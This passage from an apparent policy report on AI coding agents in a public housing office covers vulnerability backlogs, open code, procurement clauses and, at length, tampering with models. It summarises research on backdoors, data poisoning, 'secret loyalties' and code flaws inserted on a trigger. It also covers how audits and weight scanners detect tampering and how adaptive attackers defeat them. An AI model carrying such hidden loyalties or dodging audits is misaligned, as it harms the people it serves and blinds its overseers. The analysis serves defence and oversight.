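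The ledger is an imperfect measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. VulnCheck found several cases where a fix seems to have come out before the report, so someone else may have found the flaw first. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and says on the dashboard that these may include false positives. It also lowered some totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). These problems affect the exact percentage, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap between 217 and 4,866.

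Findings also queue before they reach the maintainers. Five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 2,736 of 26,153 findings, about 10%, had reached the ledger. Anthropic had described human checking of its findings as the step that limited the rate of disclosure.

The ledger normally omits the project's name and the type of flaw until the project has repaired it or the disclosure period has ended. The housing office's PDF package may therefore have a reported flaw in the backlog that even a perfect bill of materials would not reveal. The office should limit the damage an unknown flaw could do. It can run the PDF reader as a separate program that has no access to the internet or the payment system and passes on only the figures it extracts.

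The office also has to repair its own code. Suppose an AI scanner finds 120 real flaws in its programs, and each takes six hours to repair, test and review. An engineer with 20 hours a week for this work would need 36 weeks. If an agent writes the repairs and the engineer spends two hours checking each one, the work takes 12 weeks. However, each repair is then AI-written code and has to pass the same checks as any other. An office should estimate its capacity for repairs before it buys a scanner. It should first repair flaws that outsiders can reach or that affect payments.

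### Publishing the source code

British policy is that code produced with public money should be open by default. Officials have asked whether this is still wise now that AI can search published code for flaws. The government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, recommends keeping code open and improving how flaws are fixed. It argues that publishing code doesn't create weaknesses. Publication can modestly reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up analysis, and AI may increase this effect, but attackers can also probe running services and examine packages without the source.

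Making code private has drawbacks. Outsiders scrutinize it less, other offices can't reuse it, and its owners may feel safe enough to postpone repairs. If the code was public before, attackers may already have copies.

People who know the benefit rules can find errors in published code without any skill in security. A tenants' adviser who read the payslip program's code could notice that it multiplies weekly wages by four, and could tell the office before it had miscalculated hundreds of incomes. Australian welfare advisers could have examined Robodebt's averaging formula in the same way.

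The best argument for closing code is that the office can scan its private code with AI while an outsider can't, which seems to give the defender a head start. The guidance supports its view of the main risk with user research, which is limited evidence of how attackers behave. Anthropic's scan of 1,000 projects also shows how cheaply someone can search open code on a large scale. But the head start helps only if the office scans its code and repairs what it finds. If repairs take months, attackers have time to find the flaws by other means.

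The guidance therefore lets teams publish code only if they can maintain the system. A public repository needs a named owner, a contact for reports of flaws, automated scanning and agreed deadlines for serious repairs. It must not contain passwords, internal addresses or security thresholds that would help an attacker. Teams may close code as an exception if they can describe the attacker, what the attacker would gain from publication and a realistic path to harm. They must keep the exception narrow and review it periodically.

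The housing office could publish its wage conversion and eligibility rules on these terms, but withhold the thresholds that select claims for fraud checks. If the office can't find an owner for the program or meet its repair deadlines, under the guidance its leaders should provide the staff or retire the system, because making the repository private would not fix any flaws in the running program.

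## Detecting tampering in the model that writes the code

The payslip program can pass every check of its origin and still contain a flaw that an attacker intended. If someone tampered with HB-07's model before the Provider signed it, the signatures and labels will be genuine, but the office will use them to trace the program back to a compromised model.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson explained how someone could alter a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The altered compiler would also recognise the source code of a compiler and insert the same alterations into the new copy. The culprit could then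 delete every trace from the source code, so that a reviewer who read all of it would find nothing wrong, and the backdoor would still survive in each new compiler.

A coding model can also add something that nobody asked for, but it produces source code rather than machine code, which hardly anyone reads. The review, tests and scans described earlier therefore still have a chance of catching a planted flaw.

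In other respects the office is worse off than a user of Thompson's compiler. A compiler normally produces the same output from the same source, and David A. Wheeler used this in a 2009 dissertation to expose altered compilers. In his method, an engineer rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source with the help of an independent one and compares the results bit by bit. Two sound models will write different code for the same task, so a difference between their outputs does not show that either has been tampered with. A model also has no source code that sets out what it should do. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read an intention from them directly. Thompson's attacker needed access to the compiler, but an outsider may be able to influence a model just by publishing text that its developer later uses for training.

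### From sabotage to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish two kinds of tampering in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, while subversion makes it advance the attacker's interests. Subversion ranges from a general bias through backdoors to "secret loyalties", in which a model persistently serves a hidden party. Ordinary performance tests should reveal most sabotage, but a subverted model can still score well on them.

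| Tampering | What it might mean in the city | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The model writes worse code in general | Feasible, but Banerjee and Aarne think it unlikely for now |
| Systematic bias | The model's summaries favour landlords over tenants in every case | Demonstrated in experiments |
| Triggered backdoor | The model writes sound code until a certain phrase appears in the project, then adds a flaw | Demonstrated in experiments, with one reported case in a public model |
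| Narrow secret loyalty | The model favours one landlord, but only in certain conversations | Demonstrated in experiments |
| Sophisticated secret loyalty | The model finds its own ways to help that landlord in any task and conceals them | Forecast |

The reported case concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, and after DeepSeek trained on it, users could bypass the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The case also involves safety limits rather than flaws in code.

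Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, with up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations where they were meant to, at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and at most 1% of conversations about another politician. The loyalty took about 60,000 training examples to instil, whereas a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000.

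Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secretly loyal models by how broad a range of conditions activates the loyalty and by how freely the model chooses its actions. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models activates only under narrow conditions. A model that pursued a hidden party's interests in every task would be at the far end of both scales. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the awareness and independence to do this, but they expect that to change soon.

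Undisclosed favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended. An office that found similar behaviour in HB-07 would have to correct it even if no one had planned it.

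### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Attackers can tamper with a model by poisoning its training data with examples that teach it the behaviour they want. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller and mostly private collections, which an attacker usually needs inside access to reach.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those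 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and easy to tell from working code. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The 250-document result therefore shows that dilution in a large dataset is no protection, but it does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial coding agent act against its users.

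An experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, comes closer to that case. They poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to be agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary folder name in the user's request, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned agents.

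The main experiment on harmful actions used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, far more than the gibberish experiment used. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests, though this figure comes from a single training run. Harmful actions therefore seem to need more poisoned data than gibberish, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to calculate an exact ratio.

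It remains unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that was at most 2% harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. The test closest to the city's problem, a backdoor that adds flaws to code when the date changes, was inconclusive. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack's success rate rose with size, from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning, with under 15% remaining at 1.3 billion parameters compared with about 40% at 65 million. All these models are much smaller than the leading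 commercial ones, so an office can't treat the size of its Provider's model as either a protection or a proven weakness.

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can do more. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two published models and ran them in three coding tools. When the trigger was present, the agents carried out the attacker's action in up to 96.2% of cases. Planting the backdoors took more effort than tampering with a chat model, but some of the altered models outperformed the originals on standard tests. A city engineer could therefore choose a free model from an unknown publisher for its better scores and install a backdoor with it.

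The flaw may also be in the code the model writes. In *Poison with Style* (2026), a tampered model left out proper input checks in 90.9% of programs when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it left them out in 5.8%, up from 3.4% before the tampering. That small increase could reveal the tampering, but a tester with both the original and tampered models would need about 1,200 programs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The increase would be smaller, and harder to detect, if the attacker were more careful.

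### One extra flaw a year

Suppose HB-07's model normally leaves 2.0 flaws in every 1,000 changes, and tampering raises the rate to 2.2. If the office knows the normal rate, the number of changes it must examine is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.0020 and p₁ is 0.0022. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, or a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is about 403,000 changes.

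If an untampered model leaves about 800 flaws in 400,000 changes and a tampered one leaves about 880, the difference is detectable, because chance typically moves such a count by only about 28 in either direction. An office that makes 5,000 changes a year should expect 10 flaws from the untampered model and 11 from the tampered one, but chance moves that count by about three. The office would need 80 years of data to detect the difference, and the attacker would gain about one extra flaw in each of those years.

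Even 400,000 changes is optimistic. If the office doesn't know the normal rate and has to measure it on an untampered model, it needs about 820,000 changes from each model. If it knows the rate but reviewers find only a third of the flaws, as in the study of 30 developers that Sandelin cites, it needs about 1.2 million.

A hundred agencies that each make 5,000 changes a year could together collect enough data in about ten months if they all use the same model and count flaws the same way. But pooling can also hide an attack on a single agency. If the housing office's name triggers an attack that doubles its flaw rate from 2.0 to 4.0, the rate across all 100 agencies rises only to 2.02, too little to notice. The housing office could detect the doubling from its own count after about 5,000 changes, or one year's work. Agencies should therefore examine both the pooled count and their own. If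 all 100 test their own count each year at the same threshold, two or three will see a false rise, so an alarm is a reason to inspect the code rather than to accuse the Provider. The rate may also have risen because the office took on harder work or the Provider released a worse version of the model.

### Protecting the training process

Because statistical methods detect careful tampering so late, Banerjee and Aarne put much of their effort into prevention. A developer should require several people to approve any change to training data or any release of a model. Comparing fingerprints, as attestation does, would also detect a poisoned copy swapped in for the original, but this doesn't work during training because the parameters change at every step. A developer could save a snapshot at each step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage.

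None of this keeps out poisoned documents in public text. Developers filter that text, but the filters must be extraordinarily accurate. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 would still be only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

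If a source of training data turns out to be bad, records of where each document came from let the developer find every model trained on it. The records should also show which model produced any artificial training text. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to a successor through such text, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor.

Direct checks of training data have worked on small collections. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for concerning signs. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, 0.00016% of the training data was poisoned. At that level, a sample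 of 100 documents would have about one chance in 6,000 of containing any poison, so a developer would have to scan everything. The method suits an office that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own letters. It may fail against disguised poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge missed the poisoned examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked.

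### Testing behaviour and inspecting the model

An office that rents its model can't see the training data and has to judge the model by its answers, which has worked badly. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting models to reveal a hidden loyalty to a politician, including direct questions and prompts that began the model's answer for it. When the auditors did not know which politician the model served, none of the 1,800 responses from the four main test models revealed the loyalty, even if the auditors knew what activated it. When the auditors knew the politician, the methods succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts. An automated auditing tool also failed to reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless the auditors knew both the politician and what activated the loyalty.

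This suggests that auditors should start from a list of likely beneficiaries. The city could change one fact at a time, as in the earlier test, to see whether HB-07 treats the city's largest landlords or HB-07's own Provider differently from invented ones. Even 20 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible conditions would make 1,000 combinations, each needing many runs.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs no such list. The method feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that the conversation drifts towards the trigger. It found 23 triggers across six backdoored models, compared with 10 for repeating the same prompt, and gave two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models. It found a trigger in 7% of attempts on the model where it worked best, and found none on one of the six.

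Inspectors can detect tampering better if they have the model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for published models. The scanner extracts training examples the model has memorised, looks for phrases that recur in them and tests whether those phrases change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed backdoor response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six cases involving models trained to write insecure code.

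The scanner is weaker when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

Other methods examine the model's parameters or internal signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers, which a real inspector would not. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) needed no such knowledge and recovered part of the trigger from the parameters alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the method, the method failed in all 16 cases, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor.

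That last result matters most for a public body, because a foreign intelligence service would probably study the published scanners before tampering with a model. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against careless tampering but weak evidence against tampering by a capable state. The housing office can scan a model it downloads, but if it rents one, the Provider would have to run the scan or give an independent inspector access to the model file.

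### Code from an independently built model

Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying AI from several developers and using each system to check the others' work. For the payslip program, the city could ask HB-07 and another company's model to each write the calculation from the same benefit rules. It would then run both programs on the year's stored claims and compare the results. This works even though the two models write different text.

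If HB-07's program has the faulty wage conversion and the other doesn't, the two programs will give different results for some tenants near the income limit. If the results differ on 60 claims and an officer needs ten minutes for each, finding the reason takes at most ten hours. Nobody needs to know the trigger to make the comparison, and it catches accidental errors as well as planted ones.

The comparison can't reveal behaviour that the stored claims never trigger, such as an exception for a bank account that no past claim used. The second model should therefore also read HB-07's code and list every exception that the benefit rules don't mention. Two companies' models also aren't fully independent, since both may have been trained on the same poisoned public repositories. The case for the comparison rests on reasoning, because none of the experiments above measured how many planted flaws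 it would catch.

Since no method can rule out tampering, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models in service and limiting what they can do.

### Four proposals for government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not solve these problems on their own, and propose four measures for the US government. In their proposed red-team exercises, intelligence staff would try to break into AI companies' training systems, and specialist firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. They cite a 1997 exercise in which a government team used publicly available tools to expose weak military defences, which led to lasting reforms. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for large federal contractors.

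Such exercises would show whether a company's defences hold against a real attempt, which no document from a Provider can show. But they wouldn't show whether a model already in use is compromised. Banerjee and Aarne also say they don't know how to rehearse the poisoning of public training text. The detailed results would be classified, so the city would learn only general lessons.

They also want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks with three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that commits 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. A city could use the levels to compare Providers without judging their security itself. The lowest level is the most useful for now because the higher ones depend on further research.

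The third proposal is a centre for sharing information about attacks on AI. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for one that serves operators of critical infrastructure, and Banerjee and Aarne would also include the companies that build the models. Their proposed members are AI developers, data-centre companies and national security agencies. The list omits ordinary public bodies, though only such users could supply the hundreds of thousands of reviewed code changes needed to detect a small rise in flaws. Adding them, with a common way of counting flaws, would make the centre much more useful for detection.

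Finally, they propose research programmes on detecting subversion, securing training systems and controlling untrusted models. Weight inspection fails against an attacker who adapts, which supports the case for research on detection, and their plan to have one team attack while another defends fits the problem well. But research programmes may take years to produce tools, and the city is already running HB-07's code.

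### Ordinary bugs and stolen passwords

An office with a small budget could object that this effort targets the wrong danger. In the example above, the sound model leaves ten flaws a year and the tampered one adds only one more, while someone with a stolen access token doesn't need a flaw. Banerjee and Aarne partly agree. They leave criminal groups off their list of main threats, arguing that ransomware and data theft pay better and need less skill, and they consider states the most likely attackers. In a later post, Banerjee names few successful acts of sabotage, but points out that victims seldom publicise them and that the best operations stay secret.

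A planted flaw is more dangerous than a count of flaws would suggest. Most accidental flaws are in places where nobody can exploit them or nobody looks, but an attacker chooses where to plant a flaw and knows about it from the first day. One tampered model can also put the same weakness into thousands of offices at once, whereas a stolen token gives access only to the systems that accept it.

The objection is still largely right for the housing office. Short-lived tokens, quick repairs and careful review deal with dangers the office certainly faces, and they also limit what a planted flaw could do. The office can't audit a commercial model's training and should not try, but it can add a comparison with a second model, at modest cost, for code that affects payments.

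A national government has more reason to pay for that work. *AI Integrity* recommends the research even though no one has publicly shown a state poisoning a coding model. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee treats the problem as urgent because he expects several states to have secret insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. This is one researcher's forecast, but if it came true, detection methods that fail today against an attacker who adapts would be of little help.

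## Rules, contracts and audit offices

The housing office can ask its Provider for logs, test access and notice of a new model, but the Provider can refuse unless a law or contract requires it to agree. For an auditor to get usable evidence, a rule must require the office to keep a record, and the contract must require the Provider to hand over any part of that record that only the Provider holds. An independent body must also have staff who understand the record and the right to examine it.

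Suppose the law requires the office to keep the evidence for every suspension for seven years, and HB-07 suspends a payment on 12 April. The Provider's servers hold the agent's searches and the documents it retrieved, and the contract lets the Provider delete them after 90 days. The Provider deletes them in July, so they are gone when an auditor asks for them the following February. The office has broken the law although the Provider kept to the contract, and nobody can establish what the agent searched for or retrieved.

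A better contract would have prevented this, but the process can also fail before and after the contract. If the law requires only "adequate records", the office's lawyers may not think to ask for the approver's identity. If only the office may see the Provider's records, the auditor sees only what the office chose to copy. Even with full access, an audit office may employ accountants and lawyers but nobody who can verify a hash chain.

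### Binding rules and advice

The main binding rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as deciding on benefits, whether or not the system is an agent. Canada's directive on automated decisions, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act all work this way. The South Korean act, in force since January 2026, classes AI that decides eligibility for public services as high-impact and requires human oversight and documented safety measures. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide on benefits is high-impact, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

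Under rules of this kind, an office can't escape its duties by calling its agent an assistant. But the drafters mostly had in mind a single system making a single decision, so the rules barely cover agents that pass work to other agents. Several advisory documents address agents directly, including the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety. Contract terms fall between binding rules and advice. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued an AI clause in autumn 2026 that binds a supplier once it is in the supplier's contract.

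| Document | Force | Main layer | Distinctive demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Binding on most federal institutions | Decisions | A human makes the final decision at the higher impact levels |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but the main duties for uses such as benefits start in December 2027 | Decisions | Automatic logs and trained human overseers |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | Decisions | Documented safety measures for high-impact AI |
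| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies for high-impact uses, with waivers | Decisions | Testing and impact assessment before use |
| GSA's AI clause | Conditional on a contract | Decisions and operator | Summaries of agents' actions; notice of model changes |
| Canada's guide on agents | Advisory | Decisions and operator | Logs the agent can't change; no agent without an owner |
| Australia's agentic addendum | Advisory | Decisions and operator | Reasoning logs that people can review |
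| Six-agency security guidance | Advisory | Operator | Agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Singapore Consensus | Advisory | Operator | Separate duties for developers and deployers |
| Home Office and Defra coding rules | Internal to two British departments | Code | AI-written code meets the same security standard as other code |

Code has the fewest general rules. A city that wants the British departments' checks on code has to write them into its own contracts and procedures. NIST's planned guide to agent identity would also be advisory. *Governing with agentic AI* is advisory too. Members of an OECD working group wrote it, and the group has no power over the governments it advises.

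### Logs, owners and side effects

The Government of Canada advises departments to log every action an agent takes and to keep the log in a system the agent can't change. This prevents a hijacked agent from altering the log, but an administrator still could. The office therefore still needs to deposit fingerprints of the log with an outside body.

The Canadian advice on what to log is more cautious. For each tool call, departments should record the tool, the time, the outcome and the type of details passed, but keep the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. An entry that met only this minimum would show that HB-07 called "suspend payment" with a claim number and a reason, but not which claim or what reason. The housing office should decide in writing, before launch, that overseeing suspensions requires the values.

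When an agent's owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent as part of the leaving process, unless someone else has explicitly taken it over. The same applies to agents that employees run for themselves. This is practical because someone already collects the leaver's pass and closes their accounts that week. Auditors can easily check compliance by taking the year's list of leavers, picking out those who owned agents, and searching other systems for anything those agents did afterwards. If 12 owners left and three of their agents kept working with no new owner, the department broke the rule in a quarter of cases.

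Canada's guide also includes an invented case about side effects. A department deploys an agent to draft replies to the public and route their requests. The agent has no authority to close a case, but certain replies automatically mark a case as resolved in the department's ticketing system. During a surge in requests, the agent triggers these closures, and some people receive incomplete service.

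The housing office could make a similar mistake. Suppose HB-07 may send letters asking for documents, and the payment system stops any payment 14 days after such a letter if no reply arrives. The agent can then suspend payments without an officer, although suspension isn't on its list of permissions. An auditor who reads only that list will miss this. To find it, someone has to run each permitted action on a test claim and watch what other systems do over the following weeks.

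### Reasoning logs and low-risk tasks

Under the agentic addendum to the Australian government's technical standard for AI, agents should produce reasoning logs that people can review and audit. The addendum gives one example of oversight as a "human on the loop", who watches an agent work and intervenes when necessary. When an agent suspends a payment, this is weaker than the confirmation step Canada recommends, because the officer might not intervene until after the payment has stopped.

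The experiments with hints showed that written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. An office that follows the Australian advice should therefore store the reasoning with the documents and tool results, so that a reviewer can check it against them.

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies go furthest in restricting agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this would rule out HB-07 altogether. Stopping someone's rent money is not low-risk, and even an agent that only reads and summarises claims has to handle payslips and tax data.

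Not all of the agencies' governments follow this advice. Canada's cyber security centre is one of the six, yet the Canadian guide describes agents that review applications and check them against eligibility rules, with public servants making the final decisions. The difference is partly because the agencies' job is security. The agencies also point out that tools and standards for securing agents are still immature, and that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. Their advice is a sound reason not to let HB-07 suspend payments without approval. It is a weaker reason to reject an agent that only drafts summaries inside a closed system, since officers already use software to handle the same files.

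The six agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If the tax office already reports monthly earnings for most tenants, the housing office could stop asking those tenants for payslips. It would then not need to run or audit an agent that compares their payslips with the tax office's figures.

The Singapore Consensus divides duties between the developer of a system and the organisation that deploys it. In the city's case, the Provider might be responsible for testing the model and disclosing its known faults, and the office for HB-07's permissions and for checking its decisions. This division is harder to apply when another company is involved. Many public bodies buy AI from an integrator, a firm that builds a service on someone else's model, and the integrator may know little more about that model than the office does. GSA's clause addresses this problem in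 detail.

### GSA's clause on records, changes and subcontractors

GSA published a revised draft of the clause in June 2026, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It received more than 75 comments over the summer, as Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and issued the final version at the end of September. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy change that applies before formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation. The clause became mandatory on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

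The GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a system, including an agent, that is based on a large language model and handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. So a supplier can't cancel the government's rights with a standard licence.

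*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) sets out the terms on agents' records. The contractor must provide a summary of an agent's recorded intermediate actions, its choices between models, the sources it retrieved, and any access by human reviewers. The government must be able to obtain this summary and an audit trail of administration through a documented interface.

This duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a supplier whose agent never stores the approver's identity can comply with a summary that leaves it out. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the supplier may offer a temporary substitute and its best efforts to develop the capability. An office that borrowed the clause would still have to list the fields it needs. Zava recommends retrieving one summary during the pilot and checking what is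 missing.

The clause describes the summary of reasoning more cautiously than the Australian advice does, as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

The clause gives the buyer time to test a new model. Before replacing or withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. An officer who needs ten minutes per claim could decide 299 test claims in about 50 hours, or just over six working days, so even the shorter period is long enough if the office has its test claims ready. Without them, according to Zava, the office is only waiting for the change.

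A model can change in harmful ways while keeping the same name. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its answers less accurate, but the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. If a faulty update takes effect on Monday 1 March, the contractor might notice it on Friday 19 March and report it a week later. By then, officers approving 48 suspensions a day would have approved 960 on the changed model's advice. The office would need to run its own regular tests to find out sooner.

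The clause allows the government to run automated tests on the system its own staff use, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the means. These tests are more useful than a demonstration on a separate copy, because the copy may have different instructions and filters. The government may also suspend use of the system at any time, but an office can use that right only if its staff can still process claims without the agent.

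A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The June draft also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and required daily updates, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Neither duty covers the error most likely to hurt a tenant. If HB-07 relies on last year's earnings, the suspension may violate benefits law without violating the contract, so the supplier has nothing to report. The office itself has to define such errors as incidents.

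The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or monitoring the AI. It must make best efforts to vet them, and use their statements and its own records to show that it has complied. This closes one gap between the office and the model's developer but leaves others. For example, when an outside company decides to retire a model, the contractor need only pass on the news within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

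The deletion rule could destroy evidence. When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data, including copies and any model weights it adjusted using that data, and document the deletion. If a tenant's appeal is still pending, this could remove the only version of the agent on which a reviewer could replay the decision. The clause allows the government to direct otherwise in writing, so the housing office should check for open appeals and export its logs before the contract ends.

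Ending a contract early may also be expensive. If the government terminates because the contractor is at fault, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. If decommissioning a system bought on a 400,000 order cost 250,000, the contractor would be liable for at most 100,000 and the office would have to pay the other 150,000. The office might keep a poor supplier to avoid that cost.

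### Praise and objections

Civil society groups and academics were mostly relieved by the final text. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calls it a significant improvement. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". An executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow those principles, and contractors must still supply related documents on request.

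Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody can tell what the phrase means. Anex-Ries also sees some room for officials to put political pressure on suppliers, though less than before. The vagueness of the phrase would also hamper an auditor. Two reviewers checking a benefit suspension against the rules can expect to agree in most cases, but they have no comparable standard for ideological content.

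Suppliers had objected more strongly to the June draft. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, asked GSA to withdraw it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the June version covered fewer contractors than the March one but gave them more detailed and enforceable duties.

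PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions, such as stronger protection for contractors' intellectual property. But it called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, so they may have no contract with the integrator that uses the model and no reason to accept one. GSA partly met this objection. Contractors no longer have to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, or to other open-source components. The exemption does not cover models for which only the parameters are public.

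The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell to the government. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that integrators can't compel a model's developer to disclose the intermediate steps of its system. This objection has the greatest consequences for audits, and it is plausible because a small integrator has little influence over a company with a billion users. The final clause is limited to recorded functions and uses "best efforts" wording, which eases the problem for suppliers but leaves the buyer with weaker evidence.

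A buyer as large as the US government could refuse to deal with integrators that can't obtain the records, which would give developers a reason to supply them. A single city can't do this, but it can rely less on the developer by running its own software between the agent and its tools, as in Shaw's system. The city can then keep the agent's request to suspend a payment, the officer's approval and the result, though it still can't see how the model arrived at the request.

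The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged many improvements in the final clause but still expects parts of it to discourage companies from selling to the government. The clause has been mandatory for less than two months, so it is too early to tell whether suppliers will leave or whether the summaries will be good enough for an audit.

### What audit offices can examine

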